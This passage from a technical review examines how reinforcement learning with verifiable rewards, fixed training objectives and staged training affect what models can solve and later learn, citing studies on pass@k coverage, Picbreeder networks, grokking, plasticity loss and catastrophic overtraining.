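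So the optimiser affects how much variety a model keeps, even when the reward stays the same. In the last row, GRPO raised both scores on harder training problems, so it doesn't always reduce coverage. However, Ba and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, and in Zhou's experiment GRPO was still ahead of the base model at 64.

### How much of coverage is guessing?

A model can get the right answer through faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model that guesses widely could therefore appear to solve more problems than a trained model that repeats one careful but wrong solution.

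*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) corrects for this with a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR outperformed its base model on this score at every k up to 1,024.

The objection clearly applies to some of the evidence. One of Ba and colleagues' main examples is GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Thirty-two random guesses would include the right option more than 99.9% of the time, so pass@32 on this test mostly measures how much a model varies its answers.

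Lucky guesses don't explain all of the evidence, though. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME24 problems. The base model had solved seven, of which five had at least one sound solution, one had none and one was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them with at least one sound solution. These numbers are small, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO lowered pass@32 on a programming benchmark by 0.3 to 3.9 points for all three models trained on school word problems.

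### New combinations of old skills

A base model may be able to produce every step of a solution but almost never the whole solution. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.03% of attempts, and the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds is about 8%. If training raises each step to 80%, the model solves the problem about a third of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Some of the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities is therefore about whether this counts as a new ability.

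Several experiments have tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. After training, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned expressions that split the work evenly, such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 4), before long chains in which each operation depends on the last. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs improved accuracy on chains of three. This shows that the skill extended beyond the lengths used in training, although higher accuracy does not by itself show wider coverage.

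Other studies found limits. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, often to more than 69% accuracy, and then tested them on problems that needed two skills at once. The improvements seldom carried over, and accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them.

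A model may also need some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can help. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems where each result fed into the next. If earlier training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it did not improve performance, even though the models had all the separate skills. This conflicts with a 2025 study which found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. *Select and Improve* does not resolve the conflict.

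### When training extends coverage

The clearest evidence on when RLVR adds abilities comes from models whose entire training history is known. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, to exclude lucky guesses.

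GRPO raised pass@1 on problems of 2 to 10 operations but never raised pass@128, because the models could already solve those problems. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only sometimes, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard.

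Reinforcement learning also needed some relevant pretraining to build on. Zhang and colleagues presented the same kind of arithmetic in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. It succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining problems in that setting had only two. The models had just 100 million parameters and were trained only on this arithmetic, so the exact thresholds won't apply to larger models.

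Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose problems that a model fails in one attempt but solves in many. These are similar to the problems on which Zhou found the largest losses, and which base anchoring usually excludes from the reward. Whether training on them helps or harms probably depends on how often the model succeeds and what else it trains on. If it solves every training problem 5% of the time, about a third of its groups contain a correct answer, and there are no easy problems to narrow its behaviour first. A problem with a 1% success rate in an ordinary mixed set gets far less reinforcement, and a growing share of the updates comes from problems the model has already mastered.

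RLVR therefore seems most likely to extend coverage when the training problems are just beyond what the model can reliably solve, but it still succeeds often enough to learn from them. It seems most likely to narrow coverage when training continues long after accuracy has levelled off. Between these two cases, the same run can add some solutions and remove others, and accuracy alone won't show whether coverage grew or shrank.

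## When the goal is reached but the network inside is hard to build on

A network whose output is already perfect may still be a poor starting point for later learning if its internal workings are hard to extend. Sampling its output can't reveal this problem, although enough sampling will reveal when reinforcement learning has removed a rare solution. Most of the evidence for the problem comes from small networks that draw pictures, beginning with those from Picbreeder.

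### Pictures bred without a shared target

Picbreeder showed each visitor 15 pictures at a time. The visitor picked one or more as parents, and the site altered and recombined the parents' networks to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and other people could breed from it. Some visitors arrived with a picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* later recreated this set-up with vision-language models in place of the visitors.

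Each picture has its own network, which calculates the picture one pixel at a time. The inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and the output is its brightness and sometimes its colour. Each neuron applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. The bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1 equals 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a neuron that applies it to x produces mirror-image values in the left and right halves of the picture. Neurons that build on its output can inherit the symmetry. Because Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, grows its networks gradually, a symmetric neuron that appears early can shape what the network adds later.

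### Six discoveries turned into targets

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six pictures that people had evolved on Picbreeder and made each the target of an automatic search. They kept Picbreeder's algorithm and its type of network, but a program, rather than people, chose the parents. It scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the changes between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 candidates each.

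| Target | Runs that matched it | Generations, original | Generations, copies (average) | Functions and connections, original | Functions and connections, copies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | 5 | – | 9 and 12 | – |
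| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | 90 | – | 25 and 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | 74 | – | 23 and 57 | – |

The original skull evolved over 74 generations of 15 pictures, or 1,110 pictures in all. Each automatic run tried 4.5 million candidates and failed to match it. The scoring method did work on an easier problem. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the simplest picture, leaving only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

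They explain the failures with the stepping-stone argument. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the eye's ancestors looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven of its 12 generations. A more accurate measure of resemblance would penalise these ancestors more heavily, making the problem worse. The one run that recovered the eye took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate pictures did resemble an eye.

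Even when the search succeeded in copying the two simplest pictures, the networks it produced were two to four times as large as the originals. Woolley and Stanley argue that a search rewarded for resemblance corrects the picture piece by piece, adding a little structure to the network each time, and so misses the simpler function that would produce the whole shape.

The copies may instead have grown because NEAT adds structure as generations pass, and they had far more generations. In the ten runs per target shown in detail, the final networks had roughly 20 functions and 25 connections whatever the target. If piecemeal corrections drove the growth, harder pictures should have produced larger networks. The networks' small size may also have contributed to the failures, because the original skull has 57 connections and none of the ten skull runs shown ended with more than 29. Extra connections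 may have died out because they brought no immediate gain, which would fit Woolley and Stanley's argument, or the search settings may have kept the networks small.

### Choosing the targets after the fact

Woolley and Stanley chose these pictures as targets after people had found them, so it doesn't follow, as they reason, that the algorithm should have been able to find them again. The original search only had to produce something that people liked, not a skull in particular. Suppose visitors could have reached a million appealing pictures, all equally likely, and found 5,000 of them. If the site started again and visitors again found 5,000, there would be only a 0.5% chance that this particular skull was among them.

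In a footnote, Woolley and Stanley say that re-evolving the skull from scratch is "virtually impossible" even for a person. They use this to argue that visitors didn't succeed through special insight into where to look. But it also means that Picbreeder can't produce the skull on demand. The experiment had no comparison runs without a target, so it can't show that removing the target would have helped. The maze experiments are stronger evidence, because novelty search and the search for closeness both had to reach the same exit.

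Woolley and Stanley reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting pictures, including cars, dolphins and apples, rather than any single picture. That is a reasonable standard, but meeting it shows only that a search without a target can find things worth having, not that a target stops a search from reaching a goal. The comparison of 74 generations with 30,000 also leaves out all the other lines that visitors bred on Picbreeder, many of which may have led nowhere.

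A different search method can reproduce the skull even when the target is to match it pixel by pixel. Kumar and colleagues first tried gradient descent on the skull network's original wiring, with new random weights, and all three attempts got stuck. They then rearranged the network into layers, connecting every neuron to all the neurons in the next layer. They added neurons that passed values along unchanged wherever an original connection skipped several layers. The new network could still perform the same calculation, but it had many more weights to adjust. Gradient descent now easily reproduced the skull from random weights in 100,000 steps.

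### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues therefore had two networks with the same layout and practically the same output, one from Picbreeder and one from gradient descent. They call the internal organisation of the second a fractured entangled representation. It is "fractured" because the network splits single concepts, for example by computing the two sides of a symmetrical skull separately. It is also "entangled" because features interfere with each other, so that a change to the mouth, for instance, also distorts the eyes. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent features separate.

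Every neuron has a value at every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Its layered version contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the other patterns are copies that carry a value forward. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only at the output, and the 12 layers before it contain irregular patterns.

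Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. Changes to the other network's weights mostly broke the symmetry and smeared the image. Kumar and colleagues found similar differences for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder apple swung the stem from side to side, while changing weights that controlled the apple's size in the copy also altered its stem.

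The trained network might have an orderly representation spread across combinations of neurons, which looking at single neurons would miss. To check this, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations along which the activity varies most. The resulting patterns were slightly more orderly, but still much less orderly than the Picbreeder network's. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the Picbreeder network still produced recognisable skulls, while the trained network produced distorted images. Networks with ReLU neurons, a standard type in deep learning, were also disorganised.

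The difference is therefore real for these three pictures, although the evidence is mostly visual and Kumar and colleagues picked the images as notable. They published all the single-weight changes, so readers can check whether the printed examples are typical.

### What caused the difference

Kumar and colleagues give most weight to the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a face-like pattern came before anything resembling a skull. Later changes built on both. Gradient descent moved directly towards the finished picture and learned its two sides in parallel. Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have a similar problem because training presents arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic in general may develop a separate version of arithmetic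 for calculus.

But the two networks differ in more than whether training had a target. NEAT started with a small network and grew it, while gradient descent began with the full network. People also chose the Picbreeder pictures, and they tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues think the lack of a target may matter more than the use of NEAT, and they cite the bloated copies that Woolley and Stanley obtained when they gave NEAT a target. That evidence is weak because the copies' size may have little to do with the target, and no run produced a skull whose network could be compared.

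The task also didn't require the network to learn symmetry. Its training data included every pixel of the picture, so the network could reduce its loss just as well by learning each side separately. The problem may therefore be that the objective was narrow, rather than that it was fixed. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. They leave the experiment to others, but think the network might eventually switch to a single symmetrical representation, or might just accumulate more disorder while its loss improved.

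A network's design also affects whether training finds a solution built from reusable parts. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent did so only in networks of particular depths, which varied with the target, and only when certain connections were missing. Deeper and shallower networks learned fractured solutions, and removing connections helped only if the right ones remained. They developed a similarity-based pruning method to recover suitable wiring. This suggests that training towards a fixed target can produce an orderly network, but that this is hard without the right depth and connections.

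### Rewarding regular activations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to get an orderly network from ordinary gradient descent by changing the loss. The UFO of the title is a "unified factored organizer", a second, smaller network that trains alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder, which squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. Its input is the main network's activity. The main network's loss becomes

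L = L_task + λ · L_aux

where L_task measures errors in the picture, L_aux is the autoencoder's average squared reconstruction error, and λ sets how much that error counts. The main network now has to draw the picture with activity that is easy to compress.

In one version, the autoencoder compresses a single neuron's activity across all 65,536 pixels of the picture into two numbers. A symmetrical or otherwise regular pattern should lose less detail this way than an irregular patchwork. In another version, the autoencoder compresses the activity of a whole layer at a single pixel.

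Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activity before compressing it, so the main network can't lower the reconstruction error just by making its activity weaker. They also train the autoencoder only on the parts it already reconstructs best. If it trained on everything, it would learn to reconstruct the irregular patterns too, and training would put less pressure on the main network to change them.

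In the Picbreeder butterfly test, the added loss produced neurons with more regular and symmetrical patterns than ordinary training did. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks pictured are successful examples. Those networks also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately, so some of the regularity was gained by losing accuracy in the picture.

A compressible network isn't necessarily unified and factored. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the most compressed description of a skull might not include a separate control for winking or opening the jaw. In the version that compresses single neurons, the trained butterfly network had tidier patterns, but many of its neurons had redundant ones. Tidier patterns alone don't establish that one mechanism handles each concept.

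### Grokking, and a test with numbers

To measure an effect on learning, Sheppard and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later solves new examples. They used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. They trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the other half.

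In one run with ordinary training, the transformer got at least 99% of its training problems right within 1,000 steps. It then scored close to zero on the test problems for tens of thousands of steps, before reaching 99% at about step 79,000. A network can memorise its training problems one by one, but it needs a general procedure to solve the others. As with parity, the score rises suddenly but the underlying progress is gradual. Sheppard and colleagues found regular patterns taking shape inside the transformer long before its test accuracy rose, consistent with earlier work by Nanda and colleagues (2023).

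The usual way to speed up grokking is weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights towards zero throughout training and so discourages solutions that rely on large weights. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% on the test problems. The table shows the median when Sheppard and colleagues added an autoencoder, with eight runs per entry. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each part of its input.

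| What the autoencoder compresses | Trained on its best reconstructions | Trained on everything | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One neuron across many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's neurons for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

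The best version needed about a twelfth as many steps as weight decay alone. Selective training always helped, but in the two versions that compress a whole layer, even an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the number of steps by more than half. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that any narrow bottleneck may push the transformer to treat all the problems in a few shared ways.

Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000 with the fastest version, although two of its eight runs never generalised. Compressing a layer's attention weights worked in all eight runs, with a median of 16,000 steps, while compressing single neurons worked in only one of eight.

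These ratios probably overstate the practical advantage, because they count the transformer's training steps but not the computation used by the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the autoencoders by trial and error but kept weight decay at a single strength, chosen partly because it reliably produced grokking after about 100,000 steps. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. Sheppard and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers used similar methods, including a 2019 method by Bhalodia and colleagues that trains an autoencoder on a network's hidden activity. The idea that simpler activity helps a network generalise therefore has support that doesn't depend on the Picbreeder comparison.

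### Is open-ended search necessary?

An open-ended search has no final target and keeps producing new and learnable results. Kumar and colleagues suggested that training large models in a more open-ended way might make them less fractured, but they did not claim that gradient descent could never produce an orderly network. Sheppard and colleagues now say that a suitable extra loss may reduce the fracturing without giving up gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley, two of the main advocates of searching without objectives, co-wrote both papers, so they are revising their own earlier position.

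The butterfly remained the target throughout training, and the networks still became more regular. This counts against the claim that pursuing a target inevitably produces a disorganised network. It supports the narrower criticism that a loss based only on outputs doesn't measure whether the solution is orderly. Sheppard and colleagues call such losses "underspecified". A developer can keep the objective and add a loss term for internal organisation.

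In versions that train the autoencoder, the new loss changes the main network's objective as training goes on. In versions where the autoencoder keeps its random weights, the objective is fixed apart from a short warm-up. Two of these still sped up grokking considerably, so some of the benefit is available with a fixed objective.

The result bears less on discovery, because Sheppard and colleagues gave their network a finished butterfly to copy, whereas Picbreeder's visitors found the butterfly without one to copy. An extra loss may improve the network that reaches a known target, but it doesn't supply the target. Kevin Xu, in an undergraduate thesis (2026) that Sheppard and colleagues cite, also tries to improve networks that draw known pictures, using total variation, an image-analysis measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ.

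### Signs of fracture in large models

Kumar and colleagues use the picture networks as an analogy for language models. Most of their direct evidence about language models comes from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, a 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o correctly replaced every other number in a list in three trials, but failed three times when it had to do the same with the words of a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

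We would expect such failures if a model used different mechanisms for the same operation, but they could have other causes. Replacing words in a sentence differs slightly from replacing numbers, because changing "I" to "you" creates pressure to change "am" to "are". Kumar and colleagues count this interference as a sign of entanglement, but it could equally come from a strong habit of writing grammatical sentences that overrides a unified skill. Three trials per prompt are also too few to show how common the problem is.

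Studies of models' internals provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to track the state of the board using many local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two other squares were occupied. They also cite work on Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50. Both models had learned collections of special cases where a single procedure would have worked. Such a collection isn't always a defect, though, since people also estimate a sum to check an exact calculation.

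Later models can pass the old tests, as GPT-4 did when it added up the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues say this could mean either that its mechanisms had merged or that it had learned enough special cases to hide the problem. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, test answers alone can't refute the hypothesis. To test it, researchers need to examine the model's mechanisms or measure how easily it learns something new.

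Sheppard and colleagues report mixed evidence about how well newer models are organised inside. Several groups have found that language models represent counting, days of the week and colours with simple geometric structures, which suggests good organisation. Sheppard and colleagues also cite Nick Cammarata's *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), which suggests that the insides of networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. As evidence against good organisation, they cite a study in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% when prompts were reworded with the same meaning.

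They suggest that the amount of training data may explain the conflict. A model may have developed one general mechanism for a topic it has seen millions of times, but still rely on separate rules for a topic it has rarely seen. This fits early grokking experiments, in which the number of steps needed to generalise rose exponentially as the training set shrank. If the same pattern holds for language models, broad pretraining would repair fracture for common skills but not for rare ones.

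### Does the disorder slow later learning?

Kumar and colleagues argue that learning is easier when small changes to the weights produce sensible variations. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder skull's network opens the skull's mouth, while the disorganised copy has no nearby version that looks right. But this test changes one weight by hand, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and might reach the open-mouthed skull from the disorganised copy almost as quickly.

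A direct test would train both networks on the new picture, count the steps each one needs, and check how well each can still draw the old one. The grokking experiments don't test this, because they measure how fast a network masters the rest of a task it is already learning. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that Picbreeder networks often allow separate control of meaningful features, such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem. That shows they are good material for further breeding, which searches through small random changes.

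Sheppard and colleagues cite the earlier Picbreeder studies and a report by Lehman and Stanley, *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting*, as evidence that these networks can learn new things without losing old ones. The report, which they list as forthcoming, may provide evidence on forgetting.

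## When training for one stage makes the next stage harder to learn

Developers usually train an AI system in stages, starting each stage from the model that scored best in the one before. Suppose model A scores 60% after the first stage and would reach 65% after the second, while model B scores 55% and would reach 70%. A developer who compares them after the first stage will keep A, even though B would have finished higher. The picture experiments did not test this possibility, but other researchers have studied it by training networks on one task after another.

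### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting damages old abilities, while loss of plasticity makes new ones harder to learn. Forgetting happens because old and new tasks share weights. If the training data no longer includes old examples, nothing stops an update for the new task from changing weights the old task depends on. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured how far circuits (the groups of components that carry out a task) deteriorated in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers, taught the new task faster than reinforcement learning, but it also disrupted more of the original circuits and caused more forgetting.

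Loss of plasticity involves several changes in a network. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If training makes that sum negative for every input, the neuron's gradient is also zero, so gradient descent can no longer update its weights. Other neurons may become duplicates of one another, so the network has fewer distinct features to build on. Weights also tend to grow, which makes an update of the same size a smaller relative change. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

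More recent work suggests that these symptoms don't have a single cause. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that a network loses most of the useful directions of curvature in its loss before it fails to learn a new task. Curvature describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move, and with few useful directions left, gradient descent achieves little. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* distinguishes two types of plasticity loss, which may need different remedies.

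### Two thousand tasks in a row

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) give the most extensive demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet into a long sequence of tasks, each requiring a network to tell two kinds of object apart. For each task, a network with three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 new images. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

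The group's preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear network, which gains nothing from extra layers. The same decline occurred across many network designs and training settings, often after a slight initial improvement.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. Dohare and colleagues compared it at each stage with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to hurt. By 100 classes, the network trained in stages was 5% less accurate than the new one.

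Their experiment with a simulated ant is the most relevant to fixed objectives. The ant earned reward for moving forwards efficiently, and in one version neither the reward nor the environment ever changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Most of the network's neurons also went dormant during training. Even a fixed task can require continual learning in reinforcement learning, because changes in the agent's behaviour change the data it learns from. The result shows that training can destroy plasticity without any change of objective, although the score collapsed too, so this isn't a case of a high score hiding a poor starting point.

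Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training. It keeps a running estimate u of how much each neuron contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the neuron's output and the sum covers the weights w that lead out of it. Every so often, the algorithm picks the neuron with the lowest u, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new neuron from replacement for a while, because the zero outgoing weights would otherwise give it the lowest u again. In the 100-class experiment, the algorithm replaced one of the last layer's 512 neurons about every 200 updates. This eliminated the network's disadvantage against one trained from scratch.

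Dohare and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that gradient descent needs a continual source of randomness. L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, adds no randomness, yet it kept improving the ImageNet network's learning for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the ant on unchanging ground, where the weights became too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

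Networks may not lose plasticity (the ability to keep learning) over a small number of tasks, as the researchers acknowledge, and language models typically go through only a few stages of training. In a test with scrambled images of digits, smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but networks with 10,000 neurons per layer still lost some.

### When early data spoil later learning

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents cycling through a series of Atari games lose the ability to learn good policies. Early training can also harm later learning within a single task, because agents tend to overfit their earliest experiences. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this tendency "primacy bias" in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

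Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. In an extreme test, Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 experiences and updated its network on them 100,000 times before resuming normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new experiences.

In a milder version, the agent made nine updates per step and also performed poorly. The researchers then trained a network with fresh random weights on all the data this agent had collected, and it learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected the data it needed but could no longer learn from it.

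That suggested the crude remedy of periodically resetting the last few layers of the network, or all of a small network, while keeping the buffer. Resets raised typical scores by about a quarter on 26 Atari games and by about a third on simulated control tasks. They brought no major benefit where the agent was already learning well, and emptying the buffer at each reset was very harmful.

Each reset lowers the agent's score at first, but the agent then relearns from its buffer and often scores higher than it did before the reset. A training procedure that accepted only immediate improvements would therefore never use resets.

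### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tuning

A language model can keep improving during pretraining yet perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. More pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning. But once fine-tuned, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed at the level of models pretrained on half as much text.

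Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. They pretrained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size also did more damage to models that had trained longer. Smaller steps reduced the damage, but the model could then learn the new task less well.

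A simplified linear network shows why this can happen. It learns features one at a time, strongest first. A feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ², but it also gives any later disturbance something more to damage. With noise of size γ and a network of width d, learning the feature changes the loss after the disturbance by

2dγ²σ − σ²

If 2dγ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the disturbed network's loss by 0.24, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The weak features, which are learned late, still improve the undisturbed network, so the harm doesn't show up in the pretraining loss.

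The OLMo result is confounded because all the versions came from one training run in which the learning rate (the size of each update) gradually fell, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. Springer and colleagues removed that difference in the small models by lowering every model's learning rate to zero. The decay itself may still contribute to the fragility. Two later papers, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), focus on the learning rate. The second includes tests on 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens.

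Other evidence is mixed. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics. But Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so overtraining may begin at higher token counts in larger models.

The abrupt change of data between stages also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two ways to soften this change in the same setting, moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss and keeping some pretraining examples in the fine-tuning data. Both methods reduced the harm from overtraining while preserving strong performance on the new task, so an overtrained model can still be a good starting point if the change between stages is less abrupt.

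### Choosing a model for reinforcement learning

Developers of reasoning models often fine-tune on worked solutions before starting RLVR, and separate teams may handle the two stages. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model with the best score after fine-tuning also performs best after RLVR. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

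Higher accuracy after fine-tuning often didn't lead to a better result after reinforcement learning. When a Mistral model was fine-tuned on the same solutions repeatedly, its accuracy kept rising through four repetitions, but its result after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions raised accuracy faster than fine-tuning on a random selection, but led to a significantly lower final result. For a Qwen3 model, more repetition made the final result worse, even though fine-tuning had raised accuracy well above the base model's.

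Pass@64 and the loss on solutions held out of fine-tuning both predicted the outcome better. The held-out loss eventually rose as the model overfitted, even while the model's benchmark accuracy improved. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the result after reinforcement learning, where 1 means the prediction put the models in exactly the right order.

| What differed between the fine-tuned models | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
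|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and repetition | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and repetition | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 makes sense as a predictor because GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. Held-out loss isn't comparable between models fine-tuned on different kinds of examples, which explains the gaps in the table.

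Ordinary accuracy was still a fair guide, with correlations of around 0.7. Repetition was not always harmful. In most experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The study covers only mathematics and one reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning can remove a model's rare correct solutions, but it tends to damage unrelated abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Earlier abilities stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning.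 Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only when those abilities declined, and the decline was sharpest in models trained on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a model's answers on the new task move from those of the original model. They measure this with the KL divergence, which in one direction is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

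where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. Suppose a model asked for 2 + 2 answers "4" 60% of the time, "four" 20% of the time and something wrong otherwise. Rewarding any correct answer could scale the two correct ones up to 75% and 25%, a divergence of 0.22. Copying a teacher who always writes "four" pushes that answer towards 100%, a divergence of 1.61. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further.

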